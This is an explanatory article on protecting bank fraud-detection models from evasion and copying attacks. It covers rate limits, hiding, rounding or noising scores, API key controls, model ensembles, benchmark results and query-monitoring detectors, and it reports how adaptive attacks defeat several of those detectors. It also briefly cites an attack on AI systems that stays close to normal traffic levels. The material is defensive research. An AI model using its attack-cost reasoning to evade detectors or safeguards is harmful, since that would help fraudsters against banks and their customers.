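Rate limits have stopped a lot of fraud, but they were only a small part of the defence in the best-documented case. During a wave of card testing in 2022, when people were checking whether cards worked, Stripe added dozens of rate limiters to its API. They blocked nearly 40 million test transactions that year, about as many as Radar blocked in two days at the peak, when it was stopping more than 20 million attempts a day. These figures cover only card testing, and nobody has published similar ones for attempts to map a fraud model.

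### Cloud quotas protect capacity

Cloud providers also limit requests, but for a different reason. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 200 scoring calls a second for Amazon Fraud Detector, which a customer can ask AWS to raise. That allows 17.28 million calls a day, 864 times the 20,000 real-time predictions made daily by the example payment company in AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector pricing*. A thief with that company's credentials could send 1,800 queries in nine seconds without exceeding the limit.

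Quotas like this stop one customer from overloading a shared service. AWS's *Quotas* for Bedrock, a different service, warns that AWS may reject a sudden burst of requests even if the customer's total is below the limit.

A quota on the bank's key also doesn't limit individual payers, because the bank's payment system makes all the scoring calls with its own credentials. One fraudster's ten attempts arrive mixed in with everyone else's payments, and lowering the quota would affect honest customers just as much. Fraudsters might also use up the quota by flooding the checkout, and if the bank then accepted every payment it couldn't score, they would get round the model. The bank therefore needs a fallback for unscored payments, such as simple rules that run on its own computers. It also needs payment-frequency rules that count each card, account and recipient separately.

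### When a limit makes an attack unprofitable

Suppose an attack needs Q queries, and a rule allows each identity k queries per period. The identity might be a card, an account or a device. The attack then needs at least

Q / k identity-periods

If the period is a day, 100 identity-days could mean 100 accounts used for one day or one account used for 100 days. The distinction matters because the attacker pays for accounts, not days. If each identity costs c and stays usable for L periods, the expected profit is at most about

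p × G − c × Q / (k × L)

where p is the chance that the attack works and G is what it then earns.

The table uses invented prices. An account costs €20, and the attack has a 50% chance of earning €3,000, so the expected gain is €1,500. The two values of Q are close to the 328 and 1,752 queries that RayS and HopSkipJump typically needed in image experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Queries needed (Q) | Daily limit per account (k) | Account-days | Cost if accounts last one day | Cost if accounts last a week |
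|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 10 | €200 | €40 |
| 300 | 3 | 100 | €2,000 | €300 |
| 1,800 | 30 | 60 | €1,200 | €180 |
| 1,800 | 3 | 600 | €12,000 | €1,720 |

With a limit of 30 queries a day, the attack is always worth trying. A limit of three makes both versions unprofitable if the bank closes each account within a day. If accounts last a week, only the longer attack loses money. If the bank never closes them, the limit only slows the attack. An attacker can buy one account for €20 and make 300 queries in 100 days, although the bank might retrain its model before then.

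Whether an attack is profitable also depends on the gain. If the same kind of payment would work on ten victims, the expected gain rises to €15,000, and every attack in the table becomes profitable. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of the payments and of any cards lost to flagged queries, both of which can be large for a payer.

Doubling the price of an identity, c, raises the attacker's costs as much as halving the query limit, k, without slowing down existing customers. AWS directs customers worried about fake accounts to the fraud controls in its web firewall, which protect sign-up and login pages.

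Query limits are weakest against attacks that need few queries. In *JevBreak* (2026), an attack on seven AI systems unrelated to fraud needed a median of 17 to 72 queries per success, depending on the system. At three queries per account and one day per account, 72 queries would cost €480. *JevBreak* notes that 60 queries spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic. A payer would probably need more queries, because they control fewer of the inputs and see no scores.

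### Returning a decision without a score

Payers never see the score, so hiding it affects only people who can call the API.

Hiding scores makes an attacker's search harder, but the size of the effect varies. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) includes attacks on a simple text classifier that routes customer-support messages. With up to 100 queries per message, the search succeeded on 13 of 40 messages (32.5%) with scores and seven (17.5%) without them. Against a language model doing the same job, 100 attempts without scores succeeded on at least 98% of messages, even with either of two defences in place.

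*FraudBench* compares two attacks on XGBoost models using financial data. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score, while HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions. The table gives the models' PR-AUC under each attack, where lower means more damage.

| Data | Share of fraud or default | Square Attack (scores) | HopSkipJump (decisions only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle card payments | 0.17% | 0.774 | 0.002 |
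| IEEE-CIS online payments | 3.5% | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Lending Club loans | 20% | 0.179 | 0.185 |

Without access to scores, HopSkipJump reduced the PR-AUC of all three models to close to the share of fraud, which is about what random guessing would achieve. It probably did much better than Square Attack on the card payments because it could alter records more, whereas the benchmark restricted Square Attack to small changes. On the last two datasets, the HopSkipJump results come from only one or two runs. *FraudBench* also let both attacks produce invalid records. The experiment shows that decision-only attacks can still work on fraud models, but *FraudBench* doesn't report how many queries they needed.

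The evidence on how many queries an attacker needs is clearer for copying a model. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, some types of model took far more queries to copy when the service returned no scores. A service that hides scores and limits queries could therefore make copying much slower. Deliberately giving a few wrong decisions adds little protection. *Model Privacy* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, randomly reversing fewer than half of the yes-or-no answers is essentially equivalent to no defence against copying.

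### Rounding scores

Rounding hides the effect of small changes. Suppose a service rounds the scores of the earlier two-feature detector, 0.08a + 0.04b, to one decimal place.

| Input | True score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 6 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| a lowered by 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| b lowered by 1 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| a lowered by 4 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| b lowered by 4 | 0.72 | 0.7 |

After the two small changes, the attacker can't tell that a matters more than b. Larger changes still reveal this, so in this case rounding forces the attacker to make two more queries. With a more complicated model, large changes would be less reliable because the slope may vary over that range.

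AWS and Stripe already round their fraud scores to whole numbers. Recent experiments mostly compare full scores with decisions alone or with noisy scores, so there is little evidence on how much coarser rounding would help.

### Altering scores

A service can also return scores that are slightly wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the model's raw outputs by a random number before turning them into probabilities. For a model with two classes, this scales ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of fraud. On one image classifier, the method reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 60%, or to 43% with a wider range of random numbers. It has little effect on attacks that use only the model's decisions, because the most likely class stays the same.

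Fraud detection complicates this, because the threshold is rarely at 50%. If a shop declines anything above 0.25, it should accept an honest payment with a fraud probability of 0.20. But a multiplier of 0.5 raises the reported probability to 0.33, so the shop turns away a good customer. To avoid this, the service would have to apply the threshold to the true score first and alter only the number it reports. That doesn't work for merchants who set their own thresholds on the reported score.

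An attacker can also repeat a query and average the answers. When Dashtbani and colleagues let the attacker average ten answers at each step, its success rate against the narrower range of random numbers rose from 40% to 55%. *Caliber* (2026) tests a remedy on images by adding the same noise whenever the same input returns. Averaging 16 queries per image raised the accuracy of a copied model from 50.0% to 60.4% when the noise was fresh each time, but accuracy stayed at 50.3% when the noise was repeated. A fraud API would need to treat nearly identical payments as the same input, or an attacker could get fresh noise by changing the amount by a cent.

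Another defence returns scores calculated to mislead the attacker instead of random ones. The method in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* shapes the scores so that an attacker who follows their slope moves away from the boundary. It needs the model's gradient, so it doesn't suit tree-based fraud models. Attackers may also adapt. Dashtbani and colleagues broke an earlier defence of this kind by reversing the search whenever it got stuck, which raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81%. The successful searches then took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115, so the defence would still have been useful alongside a strict query limit.

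### Withholding reasons and delaying answers

The more detailed an explanation is, the more it reveals about the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, reports that an attacker could copy a small image model to 95% accuracy with 10 queries if the service returned gradients, but would need 1,000 if it returned labels. A reason code such as "unusual number of transactions" reveals much less than a gradient.

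Withholding explanations while still returning probabilities may do little to stop attackers from copying a model. In a test by Magara and colleagues on crop data, an older attack produced a copy that agreed with the original model on 80.4% of inputs. When the service withheld the ranges of feature values from its explanations, agreement fell to 39.5%. The team's own attack, which used no explanations, reached 91.6%.

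Delaying answers slows any search in which each query depends on the last answer. If each result took a day to arrive, a search with 300 such steps would take about ten months, however many accounts the attacker had. Delay would have less effect on attacks that send many test payments at once. A bank can't delay most answers this long, but it can let a low-value payment through and block the card later. This misleads the attacker but allows some extra fraud.

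### The cost to honest customers

Honest customers sometimes behave like attackers. DonorDock's *Stripe Radar Fraud Protection* advises users of the company's fundraising software who keep having trouble with card testing to add a rule that blocks payments from a network address with more than one charge in an hour. That could also block colleagues who donate from the same office. A cap on a whole shop's payments can do more damage, because a big sale may bring many times the usual number. WPForms, which makes online forms, applies a site-wide cap but lets developers change its thresholds, so a shop could raise the cap before a sale. Stripe adds that a business can also look like a card tester if it retries failed payments too often.

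Exceptions reduce these false alarms but create openings for attackers. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the example of allowing all payments from a call centre's network address. Anyone who gained access to that network could make payments that the merchant's other rules would have stopped.

Merchants also want scores because a decision alone doesn't let them set their own thresholds. A shop selling gift cards, for example, may need a stricter threshold than one selling furniture. A few risk bands, like Stripe's normal, elevated and high, would be a reasonable compromise, because they let merchants vary their response by risk while revealing less than a full score.

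The law may also require a reason. In the EU, Article 79 of the second Payment Services Directive requires a provider that refuses a payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, explain why, unless another law forbids it. The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. A bank can often give a useful reason, such as an unfamiliar recipient, without disclosing the score or threshold. A fraudster can still learn something from that reason, so a bank could give the details only after the customer has confirmed their identity.

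### Protecting the API itself

These limits do little if an attacker obtains a powerful key. Stripe gives each business a publishable key, which its website can expose, and a secret key, which must stay on its server. Card testers can use the publishable key to retry many payments through the website. With the secret key, they can create payments and save cards directly. The payment gateway Ecrypt warns that a leaked private key lets attackers bypass the checkout and any limits the shop has placed there. If a business has a fixed set of network addresses, Ecrypt recommends accepting transactions only from those addresses.

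Each key should also grant only the permissions its program needs. Alchemy, a third-party tool for building software on AWS, can give a program permission to request scores from one named detector and nothing else. A checkout server does not need AWS's *GetEventPredictionMetadata*, a separate call that retrieves details of past predictions. It also should not be able to change labels or retrain the model, because a thief who stole its credentials could then poison the model as well as try to evade it.

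Logs make stolen keys easier to detect. They should record the key used for each call, where the call came from and which order it was for, so that the bank can match scoring calls to real payments. The service that makes the calls shouldn't be able to edit the logs, or an intruder who took over that service could remove the evidence.

A test system for developers can give attackers a convenient place to attack the model. Stripe provides an isolated sandbox with separate test keys and card numbers that produce a chosen risk level, so someone who steals a test key can see how a shop handles a high-risk payment but not what makes a payment high-risk. A bank that puts a copy of its real model in a test environment loses that protection. The copy needs the same access controls and query limits as the live model. Otherwise, an attacker could query it as often as they liked without risking any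 cards.

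## Combining several models

A payment that fools one fraud model may not fool another, so a bank can run several models on each payment and combine their outputs. Many detectors, including Google's, already do this to improve accuracy. It is less clear whether combining models also helps against attackers. Fok and colleagues point out that researchers developed most defences, including ensembles, for non-tabular data and have rarely tested them on card-fraud models.

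### Four ways to combine answers

A detector with three models can average their scores and compare the average with a threshold. It can also take a majority vote, flag the payment if any model classifies it as fraud, or pick one model at random for each payment and use only that model's output.

The choice of rule matters even when the models stay the same. In the next table, the threshold is 0.60 for every model and for their average.

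| Rule | Payment scoring 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95 | Payment scoring 0.20, 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Reject (average 0.67) | Accept (average 0.50) |
| Majority vote | Accept (one objection) | Reject (two objections) |
| Any objection | Reject | Reject |
| Random choice | Reject one time in three | Reject two times in three |

Averaging the models' scores lets one very confident model determine the outcome. That helps when the model is right, but an attacker who pushes one model's score close to zero can cancel out mildly suspicious scores from the other two.

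### What three models can gain

Suppose three models each miss an evasive payment half the time and wrongly flag 5% of genuine payments, and that their mistakes are independent. All three miss the same evasive payment with probability

0.5³ = 12.5%

so flagging on any objection catches 87.5% of these payments instead of 50%. But a genuine payment now has to get past all three models, and the false positive rate becomes

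1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

In the first section's example of 10,000 payments with 100 frauds, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,412.

| Rule | Evasive payments missed | Genuine payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 50% | 5% |
| Any objection | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 0.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 5% |

If three models each miss half of the evasive payments, and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches no more of those payments than one model does. A payment passes if at least two models miss it, which happens with probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. More generally, if each model misses a share m, the vote misses 3m² − 2m³, which is about 22% when m is 30% and about 78% when m is 70%. Voting therefore lets through more evasive payments than a single model would once an attacker can fool each model more than half the time.

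Voting removes most false alarms, so a bank could lower the models' thresholds. Each model could wrongly flag about 13.5% of genuine payments before the vote's false positive rate reached 5%. Under the any-objection rule, the limit for each model would be about 1.7%. The two rules can be compared fairly by setting both to the same overall false positive rate and counting the frauds each catches. The result depends on how quickly each model's recall changes with its threshold.

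A bank can also base its response on how many models flag a payment. One flag might trigger a verification request, which honest customers can pass, while two might block the payment. That makes the 14.3% more tolerable, although it's still far above the rate of up to 5% that Google suggests for such requests.

### When models share mistakes

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the models err independently. Models trained on similar payments make some of the same errors, which is why an attack on one can also work on another. A simple way to account for this is to assume that all three models give the same answer on some share of payments and err independently on the rest.

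| Share of payments with identical answers | Missed, any-objection rule | Genuine payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 46.3% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |

The majority vote misses 50% in every row.

The table overstates the protection a defender gains, because it assumes the same overlap for evasive and genuine payments. Only attackers look for payments that fool every model, so a bank could end up with nearly all the extra false alarms and hardly any of the extra protection.

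*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how well attacks transfer between separately trained models, though for malware rather than fraud detection. Attacks on a known model succeeded 90% of the time, but only 35% of the time against a copy trained from a different random start. When the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for files that fooled them all, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Retraining the same kind of model therefore gives some protection against an attacker with one substitute, but much less against an attacker with several.

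Using different kinds of model helps more. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. They trained three groups to recognise handwritten digits. The models in the first group differed only in their random starting point, those in the second also differed in their training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture too. An attacker needed clearly more altered versions to fool the third group when only small changes to the image were permitted, and still needed more when larger changes were permitted.

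Training different models on labels from the same teacher model can undo the benefit of combining them. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied models further in this way, an attacker needed fewer different images to fool 85% of them. Each model on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the change. Something similar could plausibly happen at a bank whose models all learn from the old detector's decisions or all use the same vendor's score as an input, but nobody seems to have measured it.

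Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a bound that a bank can check on its own data. Let L be the share of altered records that a model gets wrong, and let H be the share of those records on which two models disagree. Then

|L₂ − L₁| ≤ H

If an attack makes the current model miss 80% of altered frauds, and a second model disagrees with it on only 10% of those frauds, the second model must miss at least 70%. Adding a second model can help against the attack only if the two disagree on the altered records. They could disagree about many ordinary payments and still miss the same altered frauds.

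Hsu and colleagues took many small decision trees with nearly equal accuracy, altered records to attack the best one, and tried the same records on the others. The trees whose ordinary predictions differed most from the attacked tree's resisted the attack best. The researchers suggest keeping such alternatives ready, so that an institution can switch models after discovering an attack without waiting for retraining. For a bank, this would be faster than collecting new labels. However, anyone who obtains many varied models can reconstruct more of the training data, so the spare models need as much protection as the live one.

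### Choosing a model at random

Choosing a model at random keeps the false-alarm rate no higher than the average of the models' rates, and running one model takes less computation than running three. Random selection also disrupts an attacker's search by repeated queries, because the decision boundary seems to move between answers.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it helps with two models. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single altered input fools both. Random choice beats the better model if and only if

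q > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to pick each model half the time, and the attacker succeeds at the rate

(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2

Suppose an attacker can fool one of a bank's models on 50% of inputs and another on 60%. Let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change to the input. If q is 30%, picking one of the two models at random for each input, with equal odds, lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If q is only 5%, the bank does better to use the stronger model all the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large q is hard to achieve in practice because attacks that fool one model tend to fool the other.

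In the same example, flagging every transaction that either model flags would let through at most 20%. The attacker can fool the stronger model on 50%, but for 30 of those percentage points, the other model would catch any input that does so. Choosing a model at random gives up much of that protection in return for fewer false alarms.

Published results on choosing a model at random need some care, because early tests were too weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) re-examined a defence for image classifiers that had reported gains of about 15% in accuracy under attack. The standard attack followed the average of the models' gradients. That average can point towards a decision boundary that belongs to none of the models, and the attack then fails to fool any of them. A new attack that worked through the models one by one pushed accuracy below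 that of a single adversarially trained network.

Choosing a model at random for each payment is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a payment fools one model in three, it passes a third of the time, and somebody who can submit it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Blocking the card would stop most thieves before then, but not someone with many cards or access to the API. The bank could instead assign each account a random model and keep it for a while, so that retries go to the same model. Honest customers would then get consistent answers too.

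### RESSAP: different features and random models

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines random choice with models that use different features. Its method, RESSAP, starts from an existing model and scores each feature's importance and robustness. Importance is the feature's share of the total loss in accuracy when the method shuffles each feature's values in turn. Robustness is one minus the feature's share of the total change in accuracy when the method instead adds small random noise. The feature's resilience is the sum of the two scores.

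The method then adds noise to the training data and trains a series of models on the top-ranked features. Half of the models use the resilience ranking, and the rest use importance or robustness alone. For each prediction, the method picks about a third of the models at random and adds up their probabilities.

The test used ten models, 600 artificial records with ten features each, and an attack with access only to the predicted class. The original model was an SVM.

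| Version | Accuracy on ordinary data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| RESSAP without random model choice | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |

The attack also needed more queries against RESSAP than against the SVM in 78% of cases.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of features. Random model choice adds only about three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with so few records. The attack also wasn't designed for a detector whose output can vary for the same query. An attacker who repeated each query and used the most common result might do better, as the stronger attack did against the randomised image classifiers.

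The resilience measure gives the same score of 1 to a feature with 30% of the importance and 30% of the sensitivity to noise as to a feature with 5% of each. If important features are also the sensitive ones, as one would expect, the ranking may barely separate them. And because features are added from the top of each ranking down, the highest-ranked ones appear in many of the models, so those models share a weakness.

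Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not be as complex as real data and that they haven't compared RESSAP with other robust designs. The records contain no fraud, and the label depends only on the combined size of the ten numbers. Varying the features still seems promising for payments, but a bank could choose them on better grounds because it knows which ones the payer sets and which come from history. Resistance to random noise is little evidence of which kind a feature is.

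### How FraudBench tests an attack

*FraudBench* has more realistic data and a more careful account of what an attacker can change. It covers the Kaggle card payments, the IEEE-CIS online payments, the Lending Club loans, and Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments, 0.6% of which are fraudulent. Its three model families are a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from a neural network, XGBoost, and logistic regression.

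The main attack uses the neural network's gradient and may move each feature by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale, where 1 is typically one standard deviation. The benchmark runs it under four protocols:

- Unconstrained: the attack can produce any record within the size limit.
- Filtering: the same attack runs, and the benchmark then discards the invalid records.
- Repair: the attack corrects the record after every step, so that it keeps to the main rules.
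- Repair and freezing: the attack also leaves alone the fields that a real attacker couldn't change.

Repair makes the fields of an altered record consistent with each other. For example, a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $10,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the figures are inconsistent and a lender could reject the record before the model runs. The repair step recalculates the instalment as $348.75. For payments, it prevents the attack from producing a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

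The table shows results for the undefended neural network. A valid success is a record that satisfies every rule and changes the model's prediction. The counts are averages over three runs. "Repair" and "freezing" refer to the last two protocols.

| Data | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, freezing | Valid successes, filtering | Valid successes, repair | Valid successes, freezing |
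|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | Not tested | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering left 3.7 valid successes, while an attack that repaired records and respected the frozen fields produced 2,832.3, or about one in every ten test records. A lender that relied on filtering would have concluded that the model was almost safe, when the attack was just bad at producing valid records. On Sparkov, by contrast, the unconstrained attack makes the model look much weaker than it is, because none of the attack's successful records was valid. The model kept most of its PR-AUC once the attack had to follow the rules.

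### Who controls the useful fields

Freezing fields cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3 on the online payments (IEEE-CIS) but increased them on the loans. The increase looks strange, since the attacker had fewer options.

The share of successful records that were valid explains this. With repair alone, about 73% of the successes on the loans were valid, so the attack changed roughly 2,830 predictions in all. With freezing as well, it changed about the same number and every record was valid. Changing the frozen fields had therefore broken rules while adding almost nothing to the attack. On IEEE-CIS, freezing reduced the total from nearly 200 to about four, so the attack depended on fields that a fraudster couldn't change.

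A model's robustness therefore depends on whether the attacker controls the fields it relies on for its predictions. Loan applicants state their own income, the loan's purpose and the amount, and the loan model evidently relied on such fields. Much of the useful information in the online payments came from the platform's internal features. The random forest's resistance to FRAUD-RLA may have had the same cause. A bank can check its own model by measuring how much recall remains without the fields that the payer sets.

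The result depends on which fields are treated as unchangeable. *FraudBench* describes its choice for IEEE-CIS as conservative, and a longer list of changeable fields would probably have produced more successful attacks. Like FRAUD-RLA, it also leaves out the effect of one payment on the aggregated features of the next.

The counts also overstate the danger because they include every changed prediction, even when a good loan starts to look bad. A fraudster would not alter honest customers' records to make them look worse. The PR-AUC of 0.105 on the loans is roughly the lowest possible at that default rate, which means the attack made the model rank almost every bad loan below almost every good one.

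### What the defence results show

The benchmark also compares defences, and the next table gives their PR-AUC under attack. The attacks follow the unconstrained protocol on the Kaggle cards dataset and use repair with freezing on the other datasets.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle cards | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
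| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped the neural network on three of the four datasets, most on the loans, where PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.105 to 0.316. That is slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 without any attack, but neither score is far above the 0.2 or so expected from random guessing. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the average never helped. The attack's changes were too small to trigger it, and some of the extreme values it removed were probably useful signs of fraud.

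In *FraudBench*, averaging three models appears to raise PR-AUC to 0.794 on the Kaggle cards and cut it from 0.412 to 0.030 on IEEE-CIS. The drop isn't evidence that ensembling does harm, because the ensemble may have faced a different attack from the neural network. *FraudBench* presents the ensemble column as a comparison across models and doesn't specify which attack produced it. The benchmark lists the freezing protocol only for the gradient attack, which can't run directly on XGBoost, one of the ensemble's members.

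A fairer comparison comes from Square Attack, which needs only scores and ran against all three families without constraints.

| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle cards | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |

The ensemble, which averaged the two models, performed between them every time. Averaging gives some protection against having picked the wrong model, but a bank that already knew which model was stronger would have done better to use that one.

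The good result on the Kaggle card data is weak evidence of robustness. Square Attack changed fewer than one prediction per run on average, so the scores mostly reflect ordinary accuracy. The benchmark also used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. This leaves about ten frauds in each card test, so one fraud more or less near the top of the ranking can change the PR-AUC a lot.

Filtering can mislead a bank about which model to choose. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network came first under the unconstrained Square Attack and XGBoost came last. After filtering, XGBoost came first with 0.548 and the neural network came last with 0.432, almost the same as its score without an attack. Filtering had removed most of the attack, so the new ranking probably reflects ordinary accuracy more than resistance to the attack.

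Results from other fields differ too widely to show which model family is safer. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) attacked models that detect intrusions in network traffic. The random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attacks and XGBoost 99.3%, even though the attacker was allowed larger changes than in the fraud benchmark. An exact solver, whose result doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, confirmed that the tree models were robust under those rules. XGBoost did badly on the online payments but very well on network traffic, so a bank can't assume that a robustness result from another dataset applies to its own.

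### Adversarial training inside an ensemble

An ensemble is limited by its members, so a bank might strengthen each model before combining them, but the gains vary. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) found that adversarial training raised a neural network's area under the ROC curve under attack from about 0.658 to 0.666 on credit data. That is much less than the benchmark's improvement on loans, although the measures differ. But the training made the predicted probabilities more reliable, cutting the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack from about 8 percentage points to 3.

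*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) trained tree models on the original records plus a quarter as many records altered by Square Attack. On cybersecurity data, this helped XGBoost considerably. The random forest already resisted the attack fairly well, and the extra training made it worse against attacks of moderate size. The same training may therefore not strengthen every model in a bank's ensemble. Another option for tree models is to train them on the practice frauds that Paladini and colleagues built from real transfers.

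### FraudFox: changing the weights as fraud changes

All the ensembles so far give each model a fixed role. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at Amazon that keeps changing how much each of several risk scores counts. It combines the scores x with weights w and turns the sum into a probability of fraud y. When an order's label z arrives (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine), it updates the weights:

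w_new = w_old + a × K × (z − y)

K, the Kalman gain, sets how far each weight moves, based on how uncertain that weight is. The number a controls how much new orders count relative to old ones. If the system gives an order a 30% chance of fraud and the order turns out to be fraudulent, the error is 0.7. With a = 1 and gains of 0.4 and 0.1 for two scores, their weights rise by 0.28 and 0.07.

The system also decides which orders deserve investigation, and the boundary depends on the price. It accepts an order if the probability of fraud is below

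(c + f + v × m) / (v × (m + d) + f)

where v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to an undetected fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. With invented values of m = 0.1, d = 0.9, c = $5 and f = $20, the limit is about 43% for a $50 order and 14% for a $500 order.

Fraudsters who probe the system tend to settle just on the accepted side of this boundary. Butler and colleagues therefore give labelled orders near it more influence on the next update:

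γ = β × e^(−αD)

D is the order's distance from the boundary, and α and β are settings that the system tunes by trying many combinations. With β = 1 and α = 2, an order on the boundary has a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of about 0.14. The same trials produce weightings that suit different numbers of investigators, so Amazon can switch between them when staffing changes.

The evidence that this reduces fraud is a chart of smoothed losses in the part of Amazon's system that uses FraudFox. Losses are visibly lower with the changing weights than without them, but Butler and colleagues don't quantify the reduction or give a measure of uncertainty. Evidence from a deployed system is still useful, especially since most research on fraud evasion relies on simulations. However, the chart can't separate savings from resisting deliberate probing from savings due to keeping up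 with ordinary changes in fraud.

In their other test, which is artificial, a nearly perfect score and a nearly useless one swap places partway through. Performance recovers only if the weights are updated, and it recovers faster when the system phases out old orders more quickly. This confirms that the updating works, but the test includes only one change and no attacker who responds to the new weights.

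Changing the weights could also create openings for an attacker. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that the part of an ensemble that assigns the weights may favour members that are easier to fool. In fraud detection, a model that has deterred fraudsters may have detected little fraud recently, and the system could reduce its weight just when it is needed.

Poisoning is also a risk, because an unreported fraud just under the boundary adds a false label where each label has the most influence. Waiting for labels to mature would reduce this risk but slow the adaptation that makes the system useful. A bank with a similar system could set a minimum weight for scores based mainly on history, so that a quiet month or a run of false labels could not remove their influence.

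## Monitoring queries and scores

Besides making its detector harder to fool, a bank can try to notice attacks on it. The bank can check incoming queries for signs that someone is systematically probing the detector, or watch the detector's outputs for changes that a successful attack would cause. Researchers have tested query monitoring mostly on images. Monitoring outputs needs only records that most banks already keep.

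### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker who searches by trial and error usually sends many nearly identical inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. Encode the query. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
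2. Compare it with stored queries. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
3. Raise an alarm if that average is below a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order.
4. Close the account and clear its stored queries.

Chen and colleagues tried two standard attacks on a classifier of small photographs. Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. They conclude that an attacker would need at least 200 accounts to produce one adversarial example. Two hundred accounts would cost €4,000 at the hypothetical price of €20 each used earlier for rate limits.

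Both results equal one alarm per 51 queries. The detector could hardly have raised alarms faster, since it needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one. An account that sends 50 or fewer queries therefore never triggers an alarm.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed the dependence on accounts by comparing each query with those from all users. The system cuts each image into small pieces and stores a short code for some of them. If a new image shares too many codes with an earlier one, the system treats it as part of an attack. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, although Boundary Attack took just under 40 on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded. Against the detector by Chen and colleagues, attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

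In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later defeated four such detectors with adaptive attacks. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against the best detector from close to 0% to almost 100%, and the rate was also almost 100% against the other three.

Li, Zhang and colleagues responded in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) by examining how whole groups of queries relate to each other. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack tends to produce a cluster of variations around one input, then another cluster around a slightly different one, while ordinary queries don't form this pattern. The adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against a similar detector called PIHA. Its false positive rate was 0.04%, which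 would mean 400 false alarms a day for a bank with a million daily payments.

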